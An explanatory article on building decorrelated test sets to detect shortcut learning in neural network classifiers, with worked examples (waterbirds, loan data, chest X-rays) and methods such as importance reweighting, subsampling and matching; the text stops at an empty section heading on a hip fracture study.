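# Testing neural networks on inputs whose correlation structure differs from the training data

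## What the test is and what it asks of a model

A neural network learns from examples how to label inputs. Researchers usually test it on held-out examples from the same source. Features that occur together in the training data also occur together in this standard test set, so a network can score well by relying on those correlations. A decorrelated test set removes the correlation between chosen features. Each feature value is as common as before, but knowing one feature no longer helps predict the other. The difference between a network's scores on the two sets gives evidence about what its success depended on.

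For example, a classifier might have to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Half the training images show waterbirds, 90% of them over water, and the other half show landbirds, 90% of them over land. Each cell of the table gives the share of images with one combination of bird and background, first in the standard test set, which has the same make-up as the training data, and then in a decorrelated test set.

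| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 45% / 25% | 5% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| Landbird | 5% / 25% | 45% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| Total | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

Suppose one classifier uses only the bird and mislabels one image in ten, whatever the background. Another uses only the background and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water. Both score 90% on the standard test. The background-based classifier is right on every image in the two aligned cells, which follow the training correlation, and wrong on every image in the two conflicting cells, which go against it. On the decorrelated test, the bird-based classifier still scores 90%, but the background-based one drops to 50%, which is chance accuracy.

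A flawless bird-based classifier would beat 90% on the standard test, but real classifiers make mistakes, and many use a mix of cues. One that gets 98% of aligned images and 60% of conflicting images right would score 94% on the standard test, ahead of the imperfect bird-based classifier, and 79% on the decorrelated test, well behind it. The standard set does contain 100 conflicting images in every 1,000, and anyone with background labels could score them separately, but they have little effect on overall accuracy.

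Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, trained bird classifiers with this 90/10 split and tested them at a range of other rates. The correlation is stronger in the training set of Waterbirds, a widely used dataset. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), put 95% of each type of bird in the training set on its usual background.

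### Same totals, different cells

The totals along the edges of the table are marginal distributions, which show how often each value of one feature occurs, ignoring all other features. The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which shows how often each combination occurs. In *Joint Distributions, Independence*, notes for a probability course at MIT, Orloff and Bloom (2014) state that two features are independent if every cell equals its row total times its column total, and dependent otherwise. In the decorrelated set, every total is 50% and every cell is 25%, so bird and background are independent. In the standard set, they are dependent because the cells hold 45% and 5% instead of 25%.

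You can calculate the marginals from a joint distribution by adding up its rows and columns, but you can't recover the joint distribution from the marginals alone. The textbook chapter *Joint distributions* shows this with two tables for the sum and the larger of two rolls of a four-sided die. The tables have the same row and column totals, but their cells differ. In *Marginals and Joint Distributions*, lecture slides from Cambridge, Jamnik and Sauerwald use the example of drawing numbered balls from an urn without replacement. Each draw, taken alone, is equally likely to produce any ball, but the draws are dependent because a ball can't be drawn twice.

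In the bird table, fixing the totals leaves one number free. The share of images that show a waterbird over water can be anything from 0% to 50%, and choosing it determines the other three cells. A share of 45% gives the training data, 25% makes bird and background independent, and 5% reverses the training correlation. Some tests in *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog pictures, use reversed correlations. The background-based bird classifier would score only 10% on a reversed test, which is harder than a decorrelated one. Larger tables leave more numbers free. Spawrious has four dog breeds and six backgrounds, so fixing the totals leaves 3 × 5 = 15.

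This also means that two datasets can look the same when compared one feature at a time, even if the dependence between features has changed completely. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats this kind of shift as hard to detect.

Written out, with y for the label, a for the background and x for the image, a decorrelated test set meets two conditions:

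p_test(y, a) = p_train(y) × p_train(a)

p_test(x | y, a) = p_train(x | y, a)

The first line sets the cell sizes. The second line requires each cell to contain the same kind of images as before, so only the number of images per cell changes. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole framework on an assumption like the second. Names for the distribution vary. Makar and colleagues call it "unconfounded", and *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, has a "balanced" evaluation split.

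Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, distinguish a loose and a strict sense of "correlation". The loose sense covers any relationship between two variables, while the strict sense refers to particular measures, such as Pearson's coefficient for straight-line relationships. Pearson's coefficient can be zero even when one variable determines the other, as when x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is its square. A decorrelated test set has to remove the dependence, which a zero coefficient does not guarantee.

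### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and interactions

The background here is an attribute, a labelled property of the image other than the one the model has to predict. Its correlation with the label is called spurious because it holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. Statisticians usually use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon, so brightness would predict the tides fairly well even though neither affects the other.

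Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the same birds. If the goal is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those that sampling creates. If every waterbird photograph in a collection carried a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did, the signature would predict the label only in that collection.

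A shortcut is a decision rule that works only while a spurious correlation holds. Training can produce one because the correlation helps predict labels in the training data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split a classifier's probability for a label into a factor for the core features (here the bird), a factor for the attribute (here the background), and the frequency of the label. In the 90/10 data, a water background is nine times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, so it multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by nine. Suppose a bird is half hidden and its shape favours "landbird" by four to one. Over water, the odds become nine to four for "waterbird". If shape and background are unrelated within each type of bird, "waterbird" is the best possible guess on the training distribution. On the decorrelated set, the background's factor is one, so "waterbird"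 is a bad guess. A model can therefore rely on context without any fault in its training, and Lynch and colleagues note that people use context too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which several rules give the same answers. The task is to distinguish stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels or position, and testing it on similar images cannot show which one it uses.

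Under the position rule, if all four positions are equally common, knowing only whether an object is in the top or bottom half gives no information about whether it is a star. Knowing only whether it is on the left or right gives none either, but the two facts together determine the answer. The rule therefore involves an interaction, which is the part of a function that no additive function (a sum of terms that each depend on one feature) can reproduce. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes an interaction as a case where one feature's effect depends on the state of another; the product of two features is the simplest example. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in neural networks arise at hidden units with nonlinear activation functions.

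Dependence is a property of the data, while interaction is a property of a function, and either can occur without the other. The background-based bird classifier uses a single feature, so it has no interaction between bird and background, but it still loses 40 points on the decorrelated test. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) connects the two ideas by studying the standard way of splitting a function into single-feature effects and interactions. The parts are all orthogonal, roughly meaning that they do not overlap, when the inputs are independent, but this separation holds only in a weaker form when the inputs are dependent.

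### Changes that are easily mistaken for a change of correlation

A score can fall on a new test set for reasons unrelated to dependence, such as a change in how common each label is. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in label frequencies that leaves the distribution of inputs within each label unchanged. Suppose landbirds go from 50% of the images to 80%, and nine in ten birds of each type still appear on their usual background. The background-based classifier still scores 90%, so this test set would not reveal the shortcut even though it differs from the training data.

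The attribute's own frequency can also change. Wiles and colleagues call this low-data drift when a value is rare in training and common in the test, as when a network sees only a handful of red shapes before a test with all colours in equal number. This change often accompanies a change of correlation, as it does in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues count 4,795 training images, of which the largest cell holds 3,498 (landbirds over land) and the smallest 56 (waterbirds over land). Land backgrounds make up 74% of the training set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the backgrounds, which makes bird and background independent but also lowers the share of land backgrounds to 50%. A test set with equal cells keeps the training marginals only if those marginals are even. To keep the Waterbirds marginals while removing the correlation, a test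 set would need about 57% landbirds over land, 20% landbirds over water, 17% waterbirds over land and 6% waterbirds over water.

A test can also contain feature values that never occurred in training, such as birds over snow. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this "diversity shift" and uses "correlation shift" for familiar values whose link to the label has changed. If accuracy drops on snow pictures, the model may have relied on backgrounds, or it may only handle snow poorly. New combinations of familiar values cause a milder form of this problem, as would happen if no training image showed a landbird over water. A decorrelated test avoids this when every combination it contains also has some probability in the training data, a condition called overlap. The 90/10 bird data satisfy this condition, but some of the Spawrious tests do not, since they pair dog breeds with backgrounds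 that never accompanied them in training.

Real test sets can mix all of these shifts. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) deliberately construct such mixtures, for instance by tying shape to one colour attribute in training while withholding some values of another. A decorrelated test, by contrast, is meant to change only the dependence between attributes.

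### The procedure

1. Choose the dependence. The tester names the two features, or the attribute and the label, whose link the test will remove. For the birds this is background and bird type.
2. Fix the labels. Every combination needs a correct answer, including the rare ones. A landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, but in other tasks changing an attribute can change the right answer.
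3. Build the set. The tester either selects existing inputs in the right proportions or makes new ones, as the creators of Waterbirds did by pasting cut-out birds onto other photographs.
4. Check it. The marginals should match the training data, the chosen dependence should be gone, and nothing else should have changed. Pasting, for example, can leave visible edges.
5. Measure the gap, which is performance on the standard test set minus performance on the decorrelated test set.
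6. Interpret it, preferably beside a reference model. This is a model trained on decorrelated data, or denied the attribute, that shows what score is attainable on the decorrelated test.

A large gap suggests that the model used the background, or something correlated with it. The conflicting images could also be harder, perhaps because a brown bird is difficult to see against dark water. If the reference model does well on those images, this second explanation is much less plausible.

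A small gap with two high scores suggests that the model did not need this particular dependence, though it may still use another shortcut. In the stars-and-moons problem, for example, a classifier that counts white pixels would pass a test that randomised only position. A small gap with two low scores may only mean that the model learned little. Sometimes the model scores higher on the decorrelated set. This may be chance if the test set is small, or the aligned images may be harder to classify, as images of white gulls over bright water might be.

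## Choosing which dependence to remove and fixing the correct labels

A decorrelated test set can remove the dependence between a label and an attribute, between two attributes, or among all the raw inputs. The bird test removes the dependence between label and attribute, which makes sense when someone suspects a classifier infers the bird from the background.

Removing the dependence between two attributes shows how a model performs when they no longer vary together. For example, a bank might predict defaults from each borrower's income and yearly repayments. People with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans, so few borrowers in the training data have both a low income and large repayments. A test set in which income and repayments are independent contains more such borrowers. It will probably also contain more defaults, because the label depends on both features.

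A tester can make all raw inputs independent by drawing each table column or image pixel separately from its own marginal distribution. This turns images into noise because neighbouring pixels are no longer correlated. The approach suits inputs such as bit strings, where every combination has a correct answer.

Removing one dependence can affect another. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. 90% of the waterbirds appear over water and 90% appear at dusk, while 90% of the landbirds appear over land and 90% appear by day. Then at least 80% of the images must show either water at dusk or land by day. If background and light were independent, only 50% would. A tester therefore can't make background and light independent without weakening the link between the label and at least one of them.

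Makar and colleagues list the need to know the possible shortcut in advance as one limitation of their method. They suggest that interpretability tools, such as maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction, can supply candidates, but choosing among them still takes judgement about the problem. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation were spurious whenever it failed to hold in some possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious. Researchers therefore have to pick particular test distributions, and their choice partly determines what counts as a shortcut.

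### Pairwise and full independence

With more than two features, checking them in pairs is not enough. For example, take two fair coin tosses, written as bits, and their exclusive-or, a third bit that is 1 when exactly one of the tosses is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

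In any two of the bit columns, each of the four possible pairs occurs 25% of the time, so every pair of bits is independent. But any two bits determine the third, so four of the eight possible triples never occur. If all three bits were fully independent, each triple would occur 12.5% of the time.

If the label is the exclusive-or, a tester who checks one bit at a time will miss this dependence, just as with the positions of the stars and moons. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a similar example with words in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In their toy sentiment training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorise the phrases, and it would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

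Balancing can also remove a dependence that the model needs. In the exclusive-or table, a model has to use the pair of input bits, so making the label independent of that pair would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument to whole documents, where balancing every combination of words leaves no signal. They are writing about training data, but the same limit applies to test sets, because no model can beat a constant guess if the label is independent of the entire input.

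A sensible target for several attributes is therefore

p_test(y, a₁, …, aₖ) = p_test(y) × p_test(a₁, …, aₖ)

Using the same label proportions in every combination of the chosen attributes makes the label independent of those attributes jointly. The bird itself, or whatever else should determine the answer, still predicts the label, and the attributes may remain dependent on one another. The drawback is the number of combinations of label and attributes to cover, which is already 2,048 for a binary label and ten binary attributes.

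### When the old label becomes wrong

Selecting existing examples in new proportions keeps each input paired with its original label. Altering the inputs is riskier, because if the altered feature affects the label, the original label may no longer be correct. For example, in a hypothetical loan dataset, borrowers default exactly when their yearly repayments exceed 30% of their income. If a tester shuffles the income column but leaves the recorded defaults unchanged, some of those records may no longer follow this rule.

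| Borrower | Repayments | Original income | Recorded default | Shuffled income | Correct answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 20,000 | Yes | 90,000 | No |
| B | 6,000 | 30,000 | No | 60,000 | No |
| C | 12,000 | 60,000 | No | 20,000 | Yes |
| D | 18,000 | 90,000 | No | 30,000 | Yes |

A model that has learned the rule perfectly labels all four original borrowers correctly. On the shuffled table, its score falls from 100% to 25% because the recorded labels are wrong for every borrower except B.

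A result by Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, gives the size of this error in a simple case. They study permutation importance, which measures how much a feature matters by shuffling it and recording the rise in prediction error. Suppose the outcome is an additive function plus noise that averages zero whatever the inputs:

Y = f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ) + ε

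If we replace Xⱼ with an independent draw X′ⱼ from the same marginal distribution but keep Y, even the true function has error ε + fⱼ(Xⱼ) − fⱼ(X′ⱼ), and its mean squared error rises by twice the variance of fⱼ(Xⱼ). This increase does not depend on the correlation between features, so it would occur even if the features had been independent to begin with and there were no dependence to remove. It is acceptable in a measure of feature importance, but in a decorrelated test it would penalize a perfect model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises a separate concern, that shuffling correlated features produces combinations absent from the training data.

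Reapplying the labelling rule after shuffling is one way to avoid wrong labels. This works for exclusive-or, arithmetic and simulated data, but not for real loans, because nobody can observe whether borrower A would have defaulted with an income of 90,000.

Another method is to choose the label and the attribute first and then generate the input from both. For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues used prompts that named a dog breed and a location to generate pictures with a text-to-image model. The breed in the prompt serves as the label, so the label is correct only if the model follows the prompt. Some pictures contained no dog, so the researchers ran a captioning model on the images and kept those whose captions included important keywords, such as "dog". But a caption that mentions a dog without naming its breed can't confirm that the label is correct.

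A tester can also shuffle only features known not to affect the label. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe inputs as a combination of an invariant feature, which alone determines the label, and a spurious feature. Changing the spurious feature leaves the label correct by definition, but in practice the label can be debatable. For example, one of the patterns they add to handwritten digits resembles the distinctive part of a "1". A "0" with that pattern is still a "0" in their setup, but a person might read it differently.

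Features that are safe to shuffle are harder to find in language. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose two measures. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review usually scores low on both, so swapping names is safe. The word "not" scores high on necessity, since removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning. Context also matters, since the name "Titanic" is usually irrelevant to a review's verdict but becomes relevant when the review compares another film to it.

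Researchers can test reliance on a necessary feature by holding it fixed and changing the surrounding words so that the label changes, but this introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested whether models predict that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share most of their words. On pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on HANS, a purpose-built test, but 93.6% on high-overlap pairs from MNLI, the dataset used for training. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, including passive sentences and words such as "probably". Some of the shortfall may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on shared words.

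### The unconfounded distribution

Makar and colleagues give conditions under which a decorrelated distribution has a precise connection with shortcut use. They write Y for the label, V for the attribute and X for the input. Their causal diagram has these arrows:

Y → X* → X ← V

X* is the content through which the label affects the input, here the bird's appearance. The dashed two-headed arrow between Y and V means that they are correlated but neither causes the other. A third factor, such as where people took the photographs, may influence both.

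They then consider a family of distributions in which only the link between label and attribute changes. With s for the training source and t for a test distribution, each member has the form

P_s(X | X*, V) × P_s(X* | Y) × P_s(Y) × P_t(V | Y)

Only the last factor, the frequency of each background for each type of bird, varies. If it equals P_s(V) for both types, Y and V are independent and keep their training marginals. This member is the unconfounded distribution, written P°, and an ideal decorrelated test set is a sample from it. The next section explains how to approximate P° by applying importance weights to the training data.

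Published tests don't always match P° exactly. In the paper's chest X-ray experiment, 30% of the training images show pneumonia, and sex is the possible shortcut. In the shifted test set, half the images of each sex show pneumonia. This makes sex and pneumonia independent, but it also raises the overall share of images with pneumonia from 30% to 50%.

The best possible predictor under P° uses only X* and has the same risk, or average loss, across the whole family (Proposition 1 in the paper). The background carries no information about the label under P°, so the rest of the image adds nothing once a model has X*. A model can use X* because it is recoverable from X. The predictor's risk depends only on P(X* | Y) and P(Y), which are the same for every member of the family. No other predictor with constant risk can do better, because it would also have to do better under P°, where this one is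 optimal.

Unlike the background-based classifier, the bird-based classifier from the previous section has constant risk in this sense. The paper's experiments fit the theory. When the researchers trained bird classifiers on unconfounded data, all the methods they compared maintained their performance across test sets with different correlation strengths.

A zero gap alone does not establish constant risk. For any classifier,

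risk = Σ_y P(y) Σ_v P_t(v | y) × risk in cell (y, v)

Accuracy can stay constant across the family of test sets only if each type of bird is equally easy to recognise on both backgrounds. If water made both types 10 points easier to recognise, accuracy would be the same on the standard and decorrelated sets, because half the images in each show water. It would be lower on a set with every bird over land.

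The result rests on several assumptions:

- Label and attribute have no causal link.
- The label affects the input only through X*, and a model can recover X* exactly from the input.
- The training data satisfy the overlap condition.
- The other factors in the formula stay fixed when the correlation changes.

The paper also covers only a binary label and one binary attribute. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case that fits poorly with the assumption of no causal link. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, so the label leads to the attribute. Treated lungs may also look different from untreated ones, in which case images with and without a tube would differ in more than the tube.

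### Inputs that mix label and attribute

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, arrive at the same decorrelated distribution with weaker assumptions. They call the attribute a nuisance, z, and define the nuisance-randomised distribution as

p(y) × p_train(z) × p(x | y, z)

This has the same form as P°, but without the assumption that the input contains a recoverable X* free of the nuisance, so the best predictor under the decorrelated distribution can fail under other distributions.

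One example uses numbers instead of images. The nuisance z equals a × y on average, where a sets the strength and direction of the correlation. The input consists of two noisy measurements, one of y − z and one of y + z, and the second is less noisy. When a is 0, z is independent of y, and the best predictor relies more heavily on the second measurement. When a is −2, y + z equals −y on average, so the second measurement tends to have the opposite sign to y. Adding the two measurements avoids the problem, because z cancels and leaves 2y plus noise.

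The best predictor on the decorrelated distribution can therefore still depend on the nuisance. Puli and colleagues show that if the correlation changes enough, this predictor can do worse than one that ignores the input. They restrict the model to summaries of the input that make y and z conditionally independent under the decorrelated distribution. On every member of the family, predictions based on such a summary do at least as well as ignoring the input. For telling cows from penguins, a picture cropped to the animal is one such summary. In the setting of Makar and colleagues, the whole image meets the condition because X* can be recovered exactly from it.

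The nuisance also doesn't have to be a single category. In their version of the bird task, Puli and colleagues use the outer border of each image as the nuisance, so nobody has to label the background. Their theory allows any marginal distribution for the nuisance, as long as every value remains possible, but measuring the gap still requires the training marginals.

### Independence or a reversed correlation

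Some researchers reverse the training correlation instead of removing it, as in Spawrious. Lynch and colleagues motivate one set of these tests with the example of animals that swap habitats between seasons. Puli and colleagues also use reversed tests, and in each of their image tasks the attribute appears with its usual label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

The table gives the accuracy of their ordinarily trained models. The last column gives the accuracy expected if attribute and label were independent. It is the average of the two measured scores because the labels are equally common and these rates are symmetric.

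| Task | Standard test | Reversed test | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green handwritten digits | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 91% | 66% | 78.5% |
| Pneumonia in X-rays from two sources | 89% | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy falls twice as far on the reversed set as on the independent set, but both falls come from the same difference in accuracy between aligned and conflicting images. Because 90% of the reversed set's images are conflicting, compared with 50% in the independent set, a reversed set of the same size measures accuracy on conflicting images more precisely. However, its absolute score is easier to misread. The pneumonia model is right less than half the time on the reversed set, but it would still be right 63% of the time if source and disease were unrelated.

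A reversed set also leaves the attribute informative. A classifier that associated water with landbirds would do well on it for the wrong reason. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a similar effect with coloured digits. Models trained on positive correlations between colour and label did badly when the correlation was −90%. Adding a training set with a correlation of −80% brought accuracy on the −90% set much closer to accuracy elsewhere. In a set where colour and label are independent, colour alone doesn't help a model predict the label, whichever correlation it has learned.

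A test that only weakens the correlation may reveal very little. One classifier in the previous section gets 98% of aligned images and 60% of conflicting images right. It beats the bird-based classifier, which gets 90% right, whenever more than about 79% of the test images are aligned. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) finds a related problem in most of the leading datasets it audits. Models with higher standard accuracy also do better on the shifted data, a pattern that disappears when the shift meets the paper's conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features.

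Even full independence may not change which model scores higher. If a classifier gets 98% of aligned and 84% of conflicting images right, it scores 91% on the decorrelated set, still higher than the bird-based classifier. On a reversed set with 10% aligned images, it scores 85.4%, lower than the bird-based classifier. The decorrelated test still reveals that it uses the background, because its score is 5.6 points lower than on the standard set, while the bird-based classifier's score is the same on both.

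## Building the test set from data already collected

If the held-out data include the attribute as well as the label, a tester can often remove the dependence between them without making new inputs. The tester can reweight the images so that some count more heavily, subsample by discarding images from common combinations of label and attribute, or match each image of one class with a similar image of the other. All three methods keep the original labels, but they can only use combinations that already occur in the data, and the combinations the tester needs most are usually the rarest.

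### Reweighting

Let m(y, a) be a model's accuracy within one cell. Its accuracy on the decorrelated distribution is

Σ p(y) p(a) × m(y, a)

with the sum running over all cells. The standard test set can supply every m(y, a), because only the cell sizes differ between the two distributions. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y, a), the cell's actual share of the standard set, gives

Σ p(y, a) × [p(y) p(a) / p(y, a)] × m(y, a)

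This is an ordinary average over the standard set, except that each image counts with the weight

w(y, a) = p(y) p(a) / p(y, a)

Statisticians call this an importance weight. Makar and colleagues use the same formula, with v for the attribute, to estimate risk under the unconfounded distribution. The weight is above one for combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence and below one for those that are more common.

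In a standard test set of 1,000 bird images, each cell would contain 25% of the images if the attributes were independent. The weight for each cell is 25% divided by the cell's actual share.

| Cell | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |
| Waterbird over land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird over water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird over land | 450 | 0.556 | 250 |

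The decorrelated accuracy is the total weight of the correctly labelled images divided by the total weight of all the images. If a classifier correctly labels 882 aligned images (98%) and 60 conflicting images (60%), its weighted total is 882 × 0.556 + 60 × 5 = 790 out of 1,000, or 79%.

This estimate is less precise than 1,000 images would suggest, because 100 of them carry half the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

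n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 360. If a model is equally accurate in every cell, the weighted set estimates its accuracy as precisely as 360 unweighted images would. For the bird-based classifier, which is right 90% of the time in every cell, the standard error of the accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

Counting images per cell doesn't work when the attribute is continuous. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used a continuous attribute they call pre-test probability. This is the chance that a patient's X-ray will show a given condition, estimated from discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays. They rewrote the weight in the equivalent form p(y) / p(y | a) and took the denominator from a classifier that predicts the label from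 the summaries alone. Errors in that classifier's probabilities become errors in the weights. The weight also becomes very large when a patient has a condition to which the classifier gave a probability near zero, so the researchers clipped the probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, this limits the weight of a positive image to 50. Clipping makes the estimate more stable, but it can leave some of the dependence between label and attribute in place where it changes the weights.

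### Subsampling

To subsample the bird images, a tester keeps all 50 in each conflicting cell and draws 50 at random from each aligned cell. This gives 200 equally weighted images. The subset works with any metric and is easy to share, but it leaves out 800 images. For the bird-based classifier, the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for reweighting.

This advantage of reweighting depends on where the model makes its mistakes. For the classifier with 98% and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points with either method. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 conflicting images, and both methods use every one of them.

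When the marginals are uneven, each cell's share has to be p(y) × p(a), and the largest possible test set is the smallest value of

(images in the cell) / (p(y) × p(a))

A held-out set with the same size and make-up as the Waterbirds training data would have 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds over land. Those 56 would have to form about 17% of the decorrelated set, so the tester could keep only about 330 images in total.

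Recent studies of chest X-rays have used both kinds of target. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) balanced two public collections so that men and women appeared equally often and disease was equally common in both sexes and in three age groups. This left 5,180 studies from CheXpert and 28,189 from MIMIC-CXR. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) also resampled the test set to represent demographic groups equally, but kept the prevalence of each disease. Equal representation makes groups easier to compare but can change the demographic attribute's marginal distribution.

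### When the rare cells run out

Both methods become less precise as the training correlation gets stronger. If a fraction q of the n images are conflicting and the marginals are even, as in the bird data, reweighting gives an effective sample size of 4q(1 − q)n and subsampling keeps 2qn images.

| Conflicting images in 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Images kept by subsampling |
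|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 | 200 |
| 20 | 25 | 78 | 40 |
| 2 | 250 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | Undefined | None | 0 |

In the last row, the overlap condition fails, so no weighting can show how the model handles conflicting images. It is still possible to calculate a weighted accuracy, but the result is misleading. All 1,000 images are aligned and have weight 0.5, so dividing by the total weight gives the ordinary accuracy, which is 100% for the background-based classifier. Checking the total weight would catch this mistake, because it should equal the number of images but is only 500.

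Adding attributes has a similar effect. Suppose several binary attributes each agree with the label 90% of the time and are independent of one another within each label, and the tester wants the label to be independent of all of them jointly.

| Attributes | Cells | Expected images in the smallest cell, out of 1,000 | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 360 |
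| 2 | 8 | 5 | 41 | 58 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 365 | 7 |

With three attributes, a typical set of 1,000 images has at least one empty cell. A tester can collect more data, drop an attribute or merge some of its values.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) had to compromise on their test set even with 112,120 chest X-rays to choose from. They were testing models that answer questions about images, and wanted equal numbers of images for every combination of sex, age band, finding, and whether the finding was present. Only five X-rays showed pneumonia in men aged 80 or over, so they dropped pneumonia and merged the two oldest age bands. The final test set had 72 images for each of 84 combinations, or 6,048 questions. They did not balance attributes without labels, such as the chest drains visible in many images of treated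 collapsed lungs.

In Kale and Bajwa's test set, the label is independent of sex and age within each finding. They used the set to compare models and findings, but did not compare performance on it with performance on a correlated set. Two of the five models answered "no" for all 432 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and all 432 that did not. A model that always answers "no" would score the same on any two tests with the same label frequencies, so comparing its scores would show no gap.

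### Matching

Matching is common in medicine, where a few patients have a disease (the cases) and many do not (the controls). The tester takes a case, finds the control whose attributes are most similar, removes that control from the pool and moves on to the next case. Some researchers instead choose all the pairs together to minimise the total difference. Many also set a caliper, the largest difference they allow within a pair. Because pairs only have to be similar, matching can handle continuous attributes and more attributes than a table of cells can. However, the remaining differences within pairs may leave some dependence between the disease and the attributes.

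Matching also produces a different distribution from reweighting. If every case has one matched control, all the cases stay in the test set and the selected controls have similar attributes. The label and the attributes are then approximately independent, but the attributes follow their distribution among cases, and half the patients have the disease. Strictly, this is not a decorrelated test set, because the marginals have changed.

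The change in label frequency matters less if the tester uses AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). The curve plots the share of cases a model flags against the share of controls it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with fractures get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without get 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with a fracture has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because every pair has one case and one control, making cases more common does not change the expected AUC, but changing which controls are in the set can change it a lot.

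*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* matched people with and without Parkinson's disease on a propensity score, here the probability of having the disease given age and sex. A caliper limited how far apart the scores in a matched pair could be, and 28 of the 39 cases had a match within it. On the matched set, a classifier that used only age had an AUC of 0.504, which is about chance. The voice model still reached 0.760, though with only 56 people the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.628 to 0.877.

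Wang and colleagues used both matching and reweighting on the same X-ray model. On the matched set, AUC fell significantly for all 13 labels. For collapsed lung it went from 0.879 to 0.722, and for fluid around the lungs from 0.92 to 0.85. On the reweighted set, AUC also fell for every label, but the drop was significant for only six.

The choice of controls may explain much of this difference. Matching kept almost all the positive images and selected negative images from patients whose history made the condition likely. Such patients may be harder to classify whatever cues a model uses. The model's AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.900 among the quarter of patients with the lowest pre-test probability and 0.812 among the quarter with the highest. Wang and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model relied on visual traces of a patient's history or the matched images were simply harder.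 The reweighted result is closer to the gap as defined here, because its target keeps both marginals.

### The hip fracture study

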